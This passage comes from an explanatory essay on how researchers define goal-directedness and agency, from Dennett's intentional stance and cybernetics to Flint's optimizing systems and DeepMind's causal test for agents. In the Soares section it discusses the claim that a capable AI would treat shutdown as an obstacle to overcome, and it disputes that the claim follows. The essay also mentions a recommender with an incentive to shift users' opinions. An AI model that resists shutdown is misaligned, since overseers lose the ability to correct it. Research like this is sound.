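The roundabout route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was harder to reach and a simple reactive rule does not easily explain a long journey that ends there. An agent description can therefore allow for many mistakes and still predict better than such a rule.

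The results also depend on which descriptions the observer considers. When the triangle changed its destination, the agent description won only because the researchers allowed for changes of goal. Otherwise it scored 92.1 and lost to the device description. In the random case, the observer is 92% sure that the triangle is a device, but the method had no option for "neither", and a fair four-sided die would have scored 138.6, which beats both descriptions. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the device description won easily. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but the comparison didn't include that goal, only the four balloons.

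Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, has a definition that starts from how well a system does instead of how well an observer predicts it. Imagine drawing programs at random, with shorter ones more likely. Let p be the chance that such a program would serve a given goal at least as well as the system does, and let K be the number of bits needed to state the goal and the beliefs that go with it. The system's score for that goal is then roughly

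−log₂ p − K

If one random program in 2⁵⁰ does as well as the system, and the goal takes 20 bits to state, the score is 30. Shah's function scores about zero because a program can match the system on it only by reproducing the whole policy. If the policy is n bits long, about one random program in 2ⁿ does that, and stating the function also takes about n bits. Kosoy suggests that her definition could be seen as a formal version of the intentional stance. Under her definition, unlike the prediction tests, a chess program whose moves nobody can predict can still score highly if it wins.

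### Interpretations that are merely consistent

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we already know how a system's internal states change. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the whole state of the world.) They ask whether we can read those states as beliefs and the system's outputs as the best actions for some goal, and they do not compare this description with others. For the interpretation to hold, the attributed beliefs must change exactly as Bayes's rule requires whenever the system receives an input.

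This rules out some interpretations. Suppose a thermostat has only two internal states, heater on and heater off, and a second cold reading leaves it in the "on" state. Since its state has not changed, its belief can't have changed either. We therefore can't say that the second reading made it more confident that the room was cold, but we can say that it had already learned everything it could about the temperature from a single reading.

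The beliefs need only be consistent and can be false, so a system might qualify as a rational agent in a world that doesn't exist. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as having states that influence the hidden world, although it influences nothing in the actual world.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, interpret a system's policy without considering its internal states. An interpretation consists of an environment that the system supposedly takes itself to be in and an event that counts as success. It is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to achieve at least one success. They prove that every system has a permissible interpretation, and there are usually many, which can differ greatly. For instance, an interpretation in which success is impossible is permissible for every system, because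 no policy could do better.

McGregor and colleagues prove that requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one excludes just the systems that behave randomly. A random system's policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and it can be optimal only if they are all equally good. We can always interpret a deterministic system as believing that success will become impossible as soon as it does anything else. This interpretation is nearly the same as the corrected version of Shah's utility function. A stored table of coin tosses and a lectern therefore both pass the test.

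Even a sensible interpretation can mislead an observer who looks only for beliefs. In one of their examples, a system's first step has, say, a 90% chance of success. After a success the system is in situation X, and otherwise it is in Y, but it cannot tell which. To succeed at the next step, it would need action A in X and action B in Y. It wants only one success, which it already has if it is in X, so it should choose B. An observer who sees it choose B might conclude that it believes it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

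In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same three researchers write that their results call into question whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues attempt. The results show that optimal behaviour has no distinctive feature by which an observer could recognize it. But they do little to undermine the comparison of predictions, because most of the permitted interpretations would predict worse than the alternatives. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine which interpretations are better, and they doubt that the trivial ones would often help to explain anything.

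### An observer who can calculate everything

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that some observers would have no use for the intentional stance. Martians who could predict the stock market from the motions of subatomic particles would not need the stance to predict us, just as engineers do not need it to predict thermostats. If goals exist only where the stance is needed, we would have goals from our own point of view but not from theirs.

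Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They can predict exactly how a broker's fingers and vocal cords will move when he orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human who overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone. The caller is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car with two people and a bottle will arrive within the hour. The Martian makes the same prediction, but it has to follow a vast number of physical interactions, including every near-collision on the way, and it couldn't explain how the human succeeded without doing so.

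The Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid of cells that are on or off, makes the point more exact. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell is off. Anyone who knows the starting cells can use this rule to predict every later state. One could also build a chess-playing computer out of these cells, using roughly ten trillion of them by one estimate. Dennett notes that someone who realizes the cells are playing chess can predict the next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells over many thousands of ticks.

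How much the goal of winning helps depends on what the observer wants to describe. It adds nothing to a record of every cell, because the starting pattern and the rule are enough. But if the observer wants to record only the chess moves, a description that cites the goal is far shorter than one that specifies ten trillion cells. The Martians' computing power does not change the length of either description. Nozick's objection therefore defeats the view that a system has goals only if someone needs them for prediction, but not the view in *Real Patterns*.

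Orseau and colleagues identify a harder problem that arises when computing is unlimited. If only a program's length counts, a device can include a planning routine and a statement of the goal. Its description is then longer than the agent's by at most the length of the routine, which is fixed and so matters less as data accumulate. They suggest counting running time as well. But planning adds nothing to the length or running time of their agent descriptions, so penalizing time could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the weight given to the length of an agent's goals, though nothing in the system's behaviour justifies doubling it rather than tripling it.

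One could reply that a device program that contains a goal and a planner hardly counts against the goal description. That seems right, but it changes the test. The observer now has to find the shortest program and recognize a goal in it, which can't be done by comparing two totals.

### The choice of language

A description's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the 20-bit goal takes only 5 bits in a language with a short word for it. Its total falls from 67 to 52 bits, which is less than the 57-bit total for the 10-bit mechanical rule, even though the system has not changed.

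Dennett considers the extreme case of naming each of his six frames with a letter, so that sending "F" takes far fewer than 900 bits. He answers that the naming system has to be general, and a system with a name for every possible frame needs names up to 900 bits long. In any language, fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its list of dots.

That prevents patterns from appearing everywhere, but the choice of language can still favour a few of them. Fernandez relies on a theorem that the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that this constant can be arbitrarily large, and that nobody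 has settled what makes a language reasonable.

How much the choice of language matters depends on the system. If a goal predicts better than any mechanical rule of similar length, its advantage grows with the data and eventually outweighs any fixed difference between languages. If the two predict equally well, the choice between them depends on the language, no matter how much data there is. A thermostat is close to this second case. Orseau and colleagues observe that "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. They contrast it with AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. The part that proposes moves is a huge list of numbers, but the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. A dispute about whether a thermostat has a goal may therefore be partly about vocabulary, much more so than a dispute about AlphaGo.

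### Separating goals from mistakes

Real systems make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour with two components. A reward function specifies what the system wants, and a planner turns the reward function into a policy that includes the system's biases and mistakes. They assume that an observer knows the entire policy and ask whether favouring simpler pairs of planner and reward function can identify the right pair.

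A chess program that always makes the move most likely to lose could be described as trying to lose and being very good at it, or as trying to win and systematically getting everything backwards. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner that turns it into actions leaves the policy unchanged. The two descriptions differ in length by little more than the instructions for the reversal, so simplicity gives little basis for choosing between a goal and its opposite.

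Some absurd pairs are also nearly as short as possible. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it and simply produces the policy. Another has a perfectly rational planner and a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, which is Shah's construction again. Any pair that produces the policy also describes it, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. The absurd pairs add only a few instructions to that description, so they are close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for languages that can express a handful of basic operations briefly. They also show that counting running time doesn't remove the problem, since a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy.

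They also argue that a sensible account of a human being would be longer than the absurd ones, because a full account would have to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is a conjecture, and it may not hold for simple machines. A chess program's real goal and planner could be as short to describe as any other pair, but the reversed pair would be about as short.

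The prediction tests avoid this result by assuming in advance how competent the system is. Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards only where he has to, while Orseau and colleagues consider only agents that take the best action except for random errors. Once the planner is fixed in this way, reversing the goal makes the predictions worse. But Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation of behaviour could establish them. If the assumption is wrong, the test will treat a systematic mistake as noise or as part of the system's goal. A short description can therefore show that behaviour has a pattern worth explaining, but it identifies a goal only if we already assume something about the system's competence.

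An appendix to their paper describes one way to get further evidence. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money, in which case she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chances from his behaviour and calls if they are below one half. Both procedures can lead to the same call, but someone who could read the one Alice used could tell which explanation was right, provided that its variables really stand for what their names suggest.

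## Reaching the same end from many starts and despite disturbance

An observer who can only watch a system has to assume something about its competence before she can infer its goal. Someone who can interfere with the system can also start it somewhere else, or push it off course, and see whether it still reaches the same end. A thrown ball fails this test because nothing brings it back after a knock. Since the 1940s, engineers and philosophers have tried to turn the test into a definition of goal-directedness that doesn't mention thoughts or wishes. The hardest case for them has been a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any side and returns when nudged, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

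### Steering by error

Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow spent part of the Second World War trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies, but a clock does not, because its hands are not moving towards any final position, even though people build clocks for a purpose. A gun does not qualify either, because someone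 can fire it at random. They reserve "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the object corrects its course according to the gap between its present state and the final one.

Suppose a machine that turns towards a lamp is pointing 8 degrees too far to the right. If each correction removes half of the error, the error shrinks to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1. If each correction is two and a half times the error, the machine swings to 12 degrees left, 18 right and 27 left, and never settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this kind of failure to one seen in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They still credit him with a purpose that he fails to fulfil, which a definition that required him to reach the end would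 not allow.

The pull on a marble in a bowl also depends on its "error", the distance from the bottom, and always points back toward the bottom. Only the condition about energy excludes the marble, whose energy comes from whoever lifted or pushed it. But this condition classifies some cases oddly. Rosenblueth and colleagues count a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy it uses remains outside the bird, so a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose unless it flapped its wings on the way.

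### Goals that do not exist

Rosenblueth and colleagues also hold that signals from the goal must at some time reach the object pursuing it. They allow for a snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim, since it can see the frog before it strikes. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler pressed the objection that a cat may wait at a hole with no mouse in it, in which case there is no mouse to send signals.

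Another philosopher, Richard Braithwaite, had already proposed a concept that copes better, which he called plasticity. Take a system in a given initial state and list all the sets of outside conditions under which its behaviour would end in the goal. The behaviour is plastic if there is more than one set on the list, so that the system can reach the goal along different causal chains. The waiting cat would catch a mouse that came out on the left or on the right, now or in twenty minutes. An empty hole is simply not on the list. (Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, still builds on this concept.)

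Scheffler also objected that one piece of behaviour can be plastic towards several ends. If someone put a saucer of cream anywhere near the hole, the cat would drink it. Its waiting would therefore end in cream under a range of conditions too, although it isn't waiting for cream. An experimenter could find out which one the cat is waiting for by varying where mice and cream appear over several weeks and recording where it waits. This evidence still comes from behaviour, though it takes more than a single episode to collect.

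Some goals cannot be reached under any conditions. For about two thousand years, people looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there is none, so Braithwaite's list is empty for them. Yet they were clearly trying to find one, because they knew what would have counted as success and checked their attempts against it.

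The philosopher Ernest Nagel, as Okasha reports, rejected the view that having a goal means representing it, because a tadpole develops into a frog without anything that resembles a belief or desire. He also rejected Ernst Mayr's proposal that an inner program, such as the instructions in DNA, makes a process goal-directed, because he thought a program also controls the knee-jerk reflex, which is not directed at a goal. But the tadpole shows only that representing an end isn't the only way to have a goal, and it may still be one way. If so, reaching an end reliably may be enough for a goal in some cases, but it can't be necessary in all.

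### Whether the correction could have been different

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff gave the first criterion that seems able to exclude the marble. He called it directive correlation, a relation between a response, the circumstances it has to match, an earlier event that influences both, and a later goal. Suppose an aircraft can approach on course A, B or C, and a tracking device can point a gun in direction a, b or c. The aircraft's course when the tracker reads it influences both where the gun points and where the aircraft flies next. The gun's direction and the aircraft's later path are directively correlated if the gun takes the matching direction for each course, and if only the matching pairs (Aa, Bb and Cc) lead to a hit.

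Those six combinations have to be possible. No law of physics prevents the gun from pointing in direction a while the aircraft flies on course B, so the match between the gun's direction and the aircraft's course needs an explanation, which the tracking device provides.

Nagel built this idea into his account. His example of a goal-directed system is the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90% water. When the concentration drifts, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. Nagel calls such a system plastic if it can reach its goal state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. He calls it persistent if it can, within limits, adjust its behaviour when something threatens to prevent the goal state. Since the marble is both plastic and persistent, he adds that the variables governing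 the system must be independent of one another, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

A 10-gram marble 1 cm from the bottom of a bowl with a radius of 10 cm is pulled sideways with a force of about 0.01 newtons. At 2 cm the force is about 0.02 newtons. The marble's position determines the force, so the disturbance and the correction are not independent, and Nagel therefore excludes the marble from goal-directed systems.

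Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, asks exactly which variables have to be independent, and finds a counterexample to each answer:

- If any two variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because its length changes with the temperature and the temperature does not depend on gravity.
- If there must be two independent forces that restore the goal state, a pendulum with a steel bob passes once someone puts a magnet under it.
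- If those forces must also be coordinated, the blood fails, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the water in the blood and not to each other.
- If the disturbance must be independent of the correction, the marble fails, but so does the blood, because a healthy body matches each disturbance with a correction.

In 1977 Nagel answered the last problem by making an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weights that a steam engine spins. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. If someone unhooks the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the weights, so the machine's organization connects the two, not a law of nature. Bedau replies that the marble's return also depends on how its system is put together, since the marble no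 longer returns if someone smashes the bowl.

This reply is too hasty. With the governor unhooked, an engineer can set the valve by hand to any position at any engine speed. Smashing the bowl leaves nothing comparable to set, since the ground under the marble still determines the pull at each point. We could therefore repair Nagel's condition by requiring the correction to have its own setting, which the intact system adjusts in response to the disturbance and which someone could adjust differently. The marble doesn't meet this requirement. Bedau's pendulums don't either, because neither the magnet's strength nor the rubber band's temperature changes with how far the bob has swung. If an engineer wired an electromagnet to a sensor so that its strength changed with the swing, the pendulum would meet the requirement, and it would then be a simple machine for holding a bob in place.

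Even the repaired condition admits some surprising systems, such as the Earth, which few people would say is trying to stay cool. When the Earth warms, rain increases and chemical weathering of rock speeds up. Weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet again over hundreds of thousands of years. The same temperature could occur with more or less carbon dioxide if the Sun's brightness were different, so the two are separate variables. The Earth therefore meets the condition for the same reason as the Watt governor.

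In a 1961 passage quoted by Suppes (2012) in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. Before Newton, people thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were directed at goals, but they abandoned this view as physics improved. Suppes adds that Nagel's later condition concerns variables that no *known* law connects, so which systems meet it could also change as new laws are discovered.

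### A dammed river and a homing missile

When a dam blocks a river, the water rises until it flows over the lowest gap in the rim, wherever that gap leads. If that gap is the top of the dam, the river continues to the sea and can seem to have overcome an obstacle. If the dam is 40 metres high and a pass at 35 metres leads into a valley with no outlet, the water goes through the pass and ends up in that valley instead. Rising is its only response to any obstacle, and the inflow and the shape of the ground determine how far it rises.

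When the target aircraft turns, a homing missile's seeker measures the new direction and moves the fins. If someone disconnects the seeker, any fin angle can occur with any target direction. The missile therefore meets both Sommerhoff's condition and the repaired version of Nagel's, while the river meets neither.

It is less clear which goal the missile is pursuing. As a heat-seeking missile chases an aircraft, it approaches the aircraft, the hottest thing in view and the pilot's seat, and any correction that brings it back towards one brings it back towards the others. If the aircraft releases a flare and the missile turns to follow it, the missile was tracking heat, even if its designers cared only about the aircraft. But no disturbance can separate two ends that always go together by a law of nature, such as keeping a gas in a rigid container at a constant temperature and keeping it at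 a constant pressure, so evidence from disturbances can't settle which of those a controller pursues.

Faults raise a related problem. A thermostat that reads three degrees too low will hold a room at 23 degrees when someone sets it to 20, and it will do so plastically and persistently. Bedau regards this as an objection to the whole approach, because it implies that a defective system is directed at the wrong goal. Treating 23 degrees as the goal seems acceptable for predicting what the thermostat will do, but it leaves out the sense in which the thermostat is failing.

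Bedau concludes that no condition on causes alone will work. He thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom doesn't benefit anyone or anything. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same motion would belong to a goal-directed system. He treats benefit as necessary but not sufficient, and he allows in a footnote that a benefit someone merely believed in or intended may meet this requirement.

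The Earth meets Bedau's requirement, since a steady climate is good for the plants that live on it. But the requirement excludes some important cases, such as the agent that ignored the coin and ran to where the coin used to be. This benefited nobody, and the agent's designers had intended something else. To predict what the agent will do, we still need to know where it is heading, and the requirement would rule out the most natural way to say so, which is that reaching that place is its goal.

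### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's approach was to measure how much a system achieves. As Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The ground of optimization*, Yudkowsky looks at a part of the world that has ended up in a state some agent prefers, and asks how unlikely it was that a state at least as good would arise spontaneously. He expresses the answer in bits:

optimization power = −log₂ (probability of an outcome ranked at least as high)

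An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good.

The probability depends on a ranking of outcomes and on a baseline, which is an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a delivery robot has to put a parcel into one of 1,024 lockers, and the parcel ends up in locker 1.

| What counts as better | Baseline | Chance of doing as well | Bits |
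|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the door (locker 1 is the closest) | All lockers equally likely | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| In the bottom row of 256 lockers, which includes locker 1 | All lockers equally likely | 1 in 4 | 2 |
| Closer to the window (locker 1 is the 512th closest) | All lockers equally likely | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Closer to the door | A chute drops half of all parcels into locker 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

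The robot does the same thing in every row. If the baseline includes the robot itself, and the robot always succeeds, the figure falls to zero. Using the measure therefore requires knowing what the world would be like without the system, which is easy to describe for a robot and a locker room but much harder for something that has always been part of its surroundings.

A marble released in a bowl rolls to the bottom on its own, so it scores zero bits against a baseline of ordinary physics. It scores 10 bits against a baseline in which the marble is equally likely to stop in any of 1,024 equal patches of the bowl.

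Luck can also earn a high score if someone chooses the ranking afterwards. A stone that lands on one of 1,024 paving slabs scores 10 bits if that slab is then ranked first. *Defining optimization* compares choosing the ranking this way to arguing that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function, and treats it as a problem that a good definition has to address. One remedy is to fix the ranking in advance and repeat the trial, since a stone has about one chance in a billion of landing on the same named slab three times in a row. Yudkowsky's definition measures how effectively an agent gets what it wants. It presupposes an agent with preferences, so it was not meant to test whether there is one.

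Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, showed that such a definition can count things as optimizers when they are not. A bottle cap keeps water inside a bottle, where the water has far fewer possible arrangements than if it could also be outside. If an open bottle in a rucksack would stay full on only one trip in 1,024, the cap counts as exerting 10 bits of optimization per trip, even though it only stays in place. Similarly, a person whose liver fails will stop making money, so the liver makes a large bank balance much more likely, but it would be absurd to call it an optimizer of bank balances.

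### Basins and targets

Flint answers the bottle cap example by looking at how a system reaches its end state rather than at how unlikely that state is. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The system includes both what does the work and what it works on. For example, if builders are sealed in a chamber with bricks, food and a blueprint, and someone comes in at night and knocks down a wall they have built, the builders put it up again the next day.

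| Case | Optimizing system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes | It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley and after any small push |
| Growing tree | Yes | It grows to full size even after losing a branch |
| Moving billiard balls | No | Shifting one ball changes where they all come to rest |
| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push it stays in its new orbit |
| Bottle cap | No | The target set is as large as the basin, and spilled water does not return |

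Flint's main example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². Flint notes that someone can overwrite the guess while the program is running and it will still arrive at 1.414. But he stresses that every basin (the set of starting points that lead to the target) has an edge, and this one is easy to calculate. With his step size of one thousandth, any positive guess up to about 15 works. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, a guess of 0 stays at 0, and a guess of 30 makes the numbers grow without limit.

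By this definition, the missile and its target form an optimizing system as long as the missile can keep up. A river is also an optimizing system, because rain that falls almost anywhere in its catchment reaches the mouth, and a low dam only delays it. The 40-metre dam, however, forces the river out of its basin.

The definition excludes the bottle cap for a rather narrow reason. If someone takes the cap off, puts a funnel in the neck and leaves the bottle in the rain, drops that land anywhere in the funnel end up in the bottle, even if the wind moves them sideways on the way. The target is now smaller than the basin, so the funnel and the rain form an optimizing system, although a funnel has no more of a goal than a cap does. Flint would accept this, since he says that optimizing systems include many things that are not goal-directed agents. *Defining optimization* similarly calls simple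 attractors "boring optimization" in a heading.

Whether a target set is small also depends on how we describe the system. Hot tea cools to room temperature from any starting temperature, so if we describe it by temperature, it has a tiny target and a wide basin. But if we count the possible arrangements of the molecules and their energy, the tea and the room have the same temperature in nearly all of them, so the target is large. Flint counts this way to exclude the universe, which is heading for maximum disorder, because almost every possible arrangement of matter is close to that state. But he describes the ball in the valley by its position alone. If we count molecular arrangements for the ball too, it also ends up in one of the most common states, because friction turns its energy into heat.

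Flint distinguishes the ball from a robot that moves a ball to the bottom of a valley, but only by degree. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, while a capable robot lifts the ball over it. The system with the robot is more robust because it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, but it is also fragile in new ways, since a single wrong bit in the robot's memory could disable it.

He also describes a property he calls retargetability. A microscopic change to the robot's memory can make the robot carry the ball to the top instead, as reliably as before, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place in the valley. This comes close to what Nagel wanted from independence, because in both cases the end could have been different while the laws of physics and the surroundings stayed the same. Retargetability isn't sufficient for a goal, though. A tiny switch can determine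 which of two electromagnets under a table attracts a steel marble, but the marble still only slides to wherever the pull is strongest.

Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is doing the optimizing, which he compares to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. In his view, a person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a part that it needs. Rejecting the question is reasonable for trees, where no part does the growing for the rest. But people who attribute a goal usually want to know what has it. The builders in the chamber would start on another house if given another site, whereas the bricks would do nothing without builders. Flint's definition of an optimizing system doesn't capture that difference, though he discusses it separately as duality.

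### Wanting, in a behaviourist sense

Nate Soares, also an AI safety researcher, uses the word "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from a wide range of starting points and despite a wide variety of obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. Paraphrasing Yudkowsky, he gives the example of a blender. Nobody would say that it wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk as though it had goals.

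Each obstacle the blender meets (the wrong fruit, no apples, no power) calls for a different response, whereas a marble rolls downhill whatever has displaced it. Varied responses are better evidence of a goal than simply returning to the same state after a disturbance. This also counts against describing the Earth as pursuing a goal, because it has only one, slow way to counteract heat.

Soares thinks that being good at long tasks and having wants are more or less the same thing. He was replying to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, at a time when the models were also poor at large, novel engineering projects. Such projects bring surprises, and a system can reliably finish them only if it returns to the same target after each one. Chess programs already do this on a small scale, because to win whatever the opponent plays, they must steer towards checkmate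 from almost any position. Soares adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, and that such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Soares reasonably calls the link between skill and wanting almost a tautology, because by wanting a result he means finishing the task despite all sorts of obstacles. But his conclusion about shutdown doesn't follow from this definition alone, because a system can be robust to some disturbances and not to others. Flint's example is a self-driving car that recovers when someone moves it to another part of the road but not when someone alters critical code in its memory. Similarly, an AI system might work around missing files and broken tools but stop when an operator tells it to. Whether a system that persists through the first kind of obstacle also resists the second depends on how developers train it.

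A project can also keep its target when most of its parts don't have one. A hundred engineers might design a bridge in week-long jobs, each caring only about their current job, while a manager changes the jobs whenever the plan fails. The project recovers from surprises, so in Soares's sense it wants the bridge, but an engineer who worked on one bolt may not. If AI models did the week-long jobs and a person did the replanning, the project's success would be poor evidence that the models wanted the bridge. Removing the manager for a month and checking whether the work still recovered from setbacks would be a much better test.

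## Tests that ask whether behaviour depends on its effects

A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, so it passes the tests of persistence. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes what happens if someone instead connects the thermostat to an air conditioner in place of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat still switches the machine on, and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat's switching depends on the temperature, but not on how the switching affects the temperature. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, proposed that agents are the systems whose behaviour does depend on its effects.

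They state the proposal in terms of causal models. A causal model consists of variables, such as whether there is a fire and how much smoke is in the room, and arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Every variable has a mechanism, a rule for how its value depends on the variables with arrows into it. An intervention replaces one mechanism from outside and leaves the others alone, which makes it possible to tell causes from correlations. For example, smoke in a room is evidence of a fire, but filling the room with smoke from a smoke machine doesn't make a fire more likely.

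### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve could. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues do not consider it an agent.

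Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle one of three squares and sets off to the left or the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The model has three variables in a row: the mouse's choice influences its position, and its position influences whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenters can change the ice, the placing of the cheese, or both:

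| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after setting off right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Right |

In the third row, the mouse does best to set off away from where the cheese probably is, because it will probably slip. The mouse needs time to learn about each change, so the experimenters put it on the squares repeatedly under the new conditions until its behaviour settles. If they moved the cheese only once, after the mouse had learned where to expect it, an unchanged choice would be no evidence of whether the mouse was pursuing the cheese.

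The procedure for finding agents then has four steps:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed, and record what responds. The mouse's policy responds to the ice and to the placing of the cheese.
2. Find out what the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the experimenters hand out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up, it has no reason to respond to the ice any more, so its position mattered only as a means. Nothing in the model lies beyond getting the cheese, so the mouse's response to that variable passes this check.
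3. Find out whether the mouse responds because of what its choice achieves. If the floor carries it left or right at random whatever it chooses, it should stop responding to the placing of the cheese.
4. Label the results. A variable whose policy passes these checks is a decision, and the variable that matters for its own sake is the utility. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way belong to the same agent.

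The procedure stops at the first step for the rock. The experimenters widen the pipe, which changes how the rock's size affects the flow, and the rock does not respond. The model therefore contains no decision and no agent.

Kenton and colleagues use the example of the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues' test, which compares agent and device descriptions of a system. Because that test considers only what the system actually does, it may count something as an agent when it behaves optimally by accident. Kenton and colleagues add that a system with a single two-way choice produces too little behaviour to compress, whereas even a single choice can change when its effects do.

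This test is stricter than the tests of persistence. A homing missile corrects its course when the target turns, but if someone crosses the wires to its fins, every correction makes the error worse. Unless the missile can detect the fault and relearn how to steer, it fails the test in the same way as the rewired thermostat.

The test can also identify what a system is trying to influence. Earlier researchers proposed a recommender system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people's opinions reacted differently to the recommended content, the click data would differ, and so would the trained recommender. Its policy therefore depends on how it changes people's opinions, which the original diagram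 of the system did not show.

### What counts as adapting

A thermostat does not adapt if its heater is replaced with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself, but that it is one when considered together with the process that created it. They say the same about most systems trained with rewards. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and would not respond to a change in what its actions do, but training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy.

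MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, borrow Dennett's scale of ways to adapt. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts and how well it performs afterwards, which would make adaptation a matter of degree.

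The AI researcher Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton's online summary of *Discovering Agents* (2022), asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that humans would have evolved a different reflex in a different environment. He therefore attributed the decision to evolution, just as he thought a thermostat's agency came from its designers. He hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves. Humans would qualify, since they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again.

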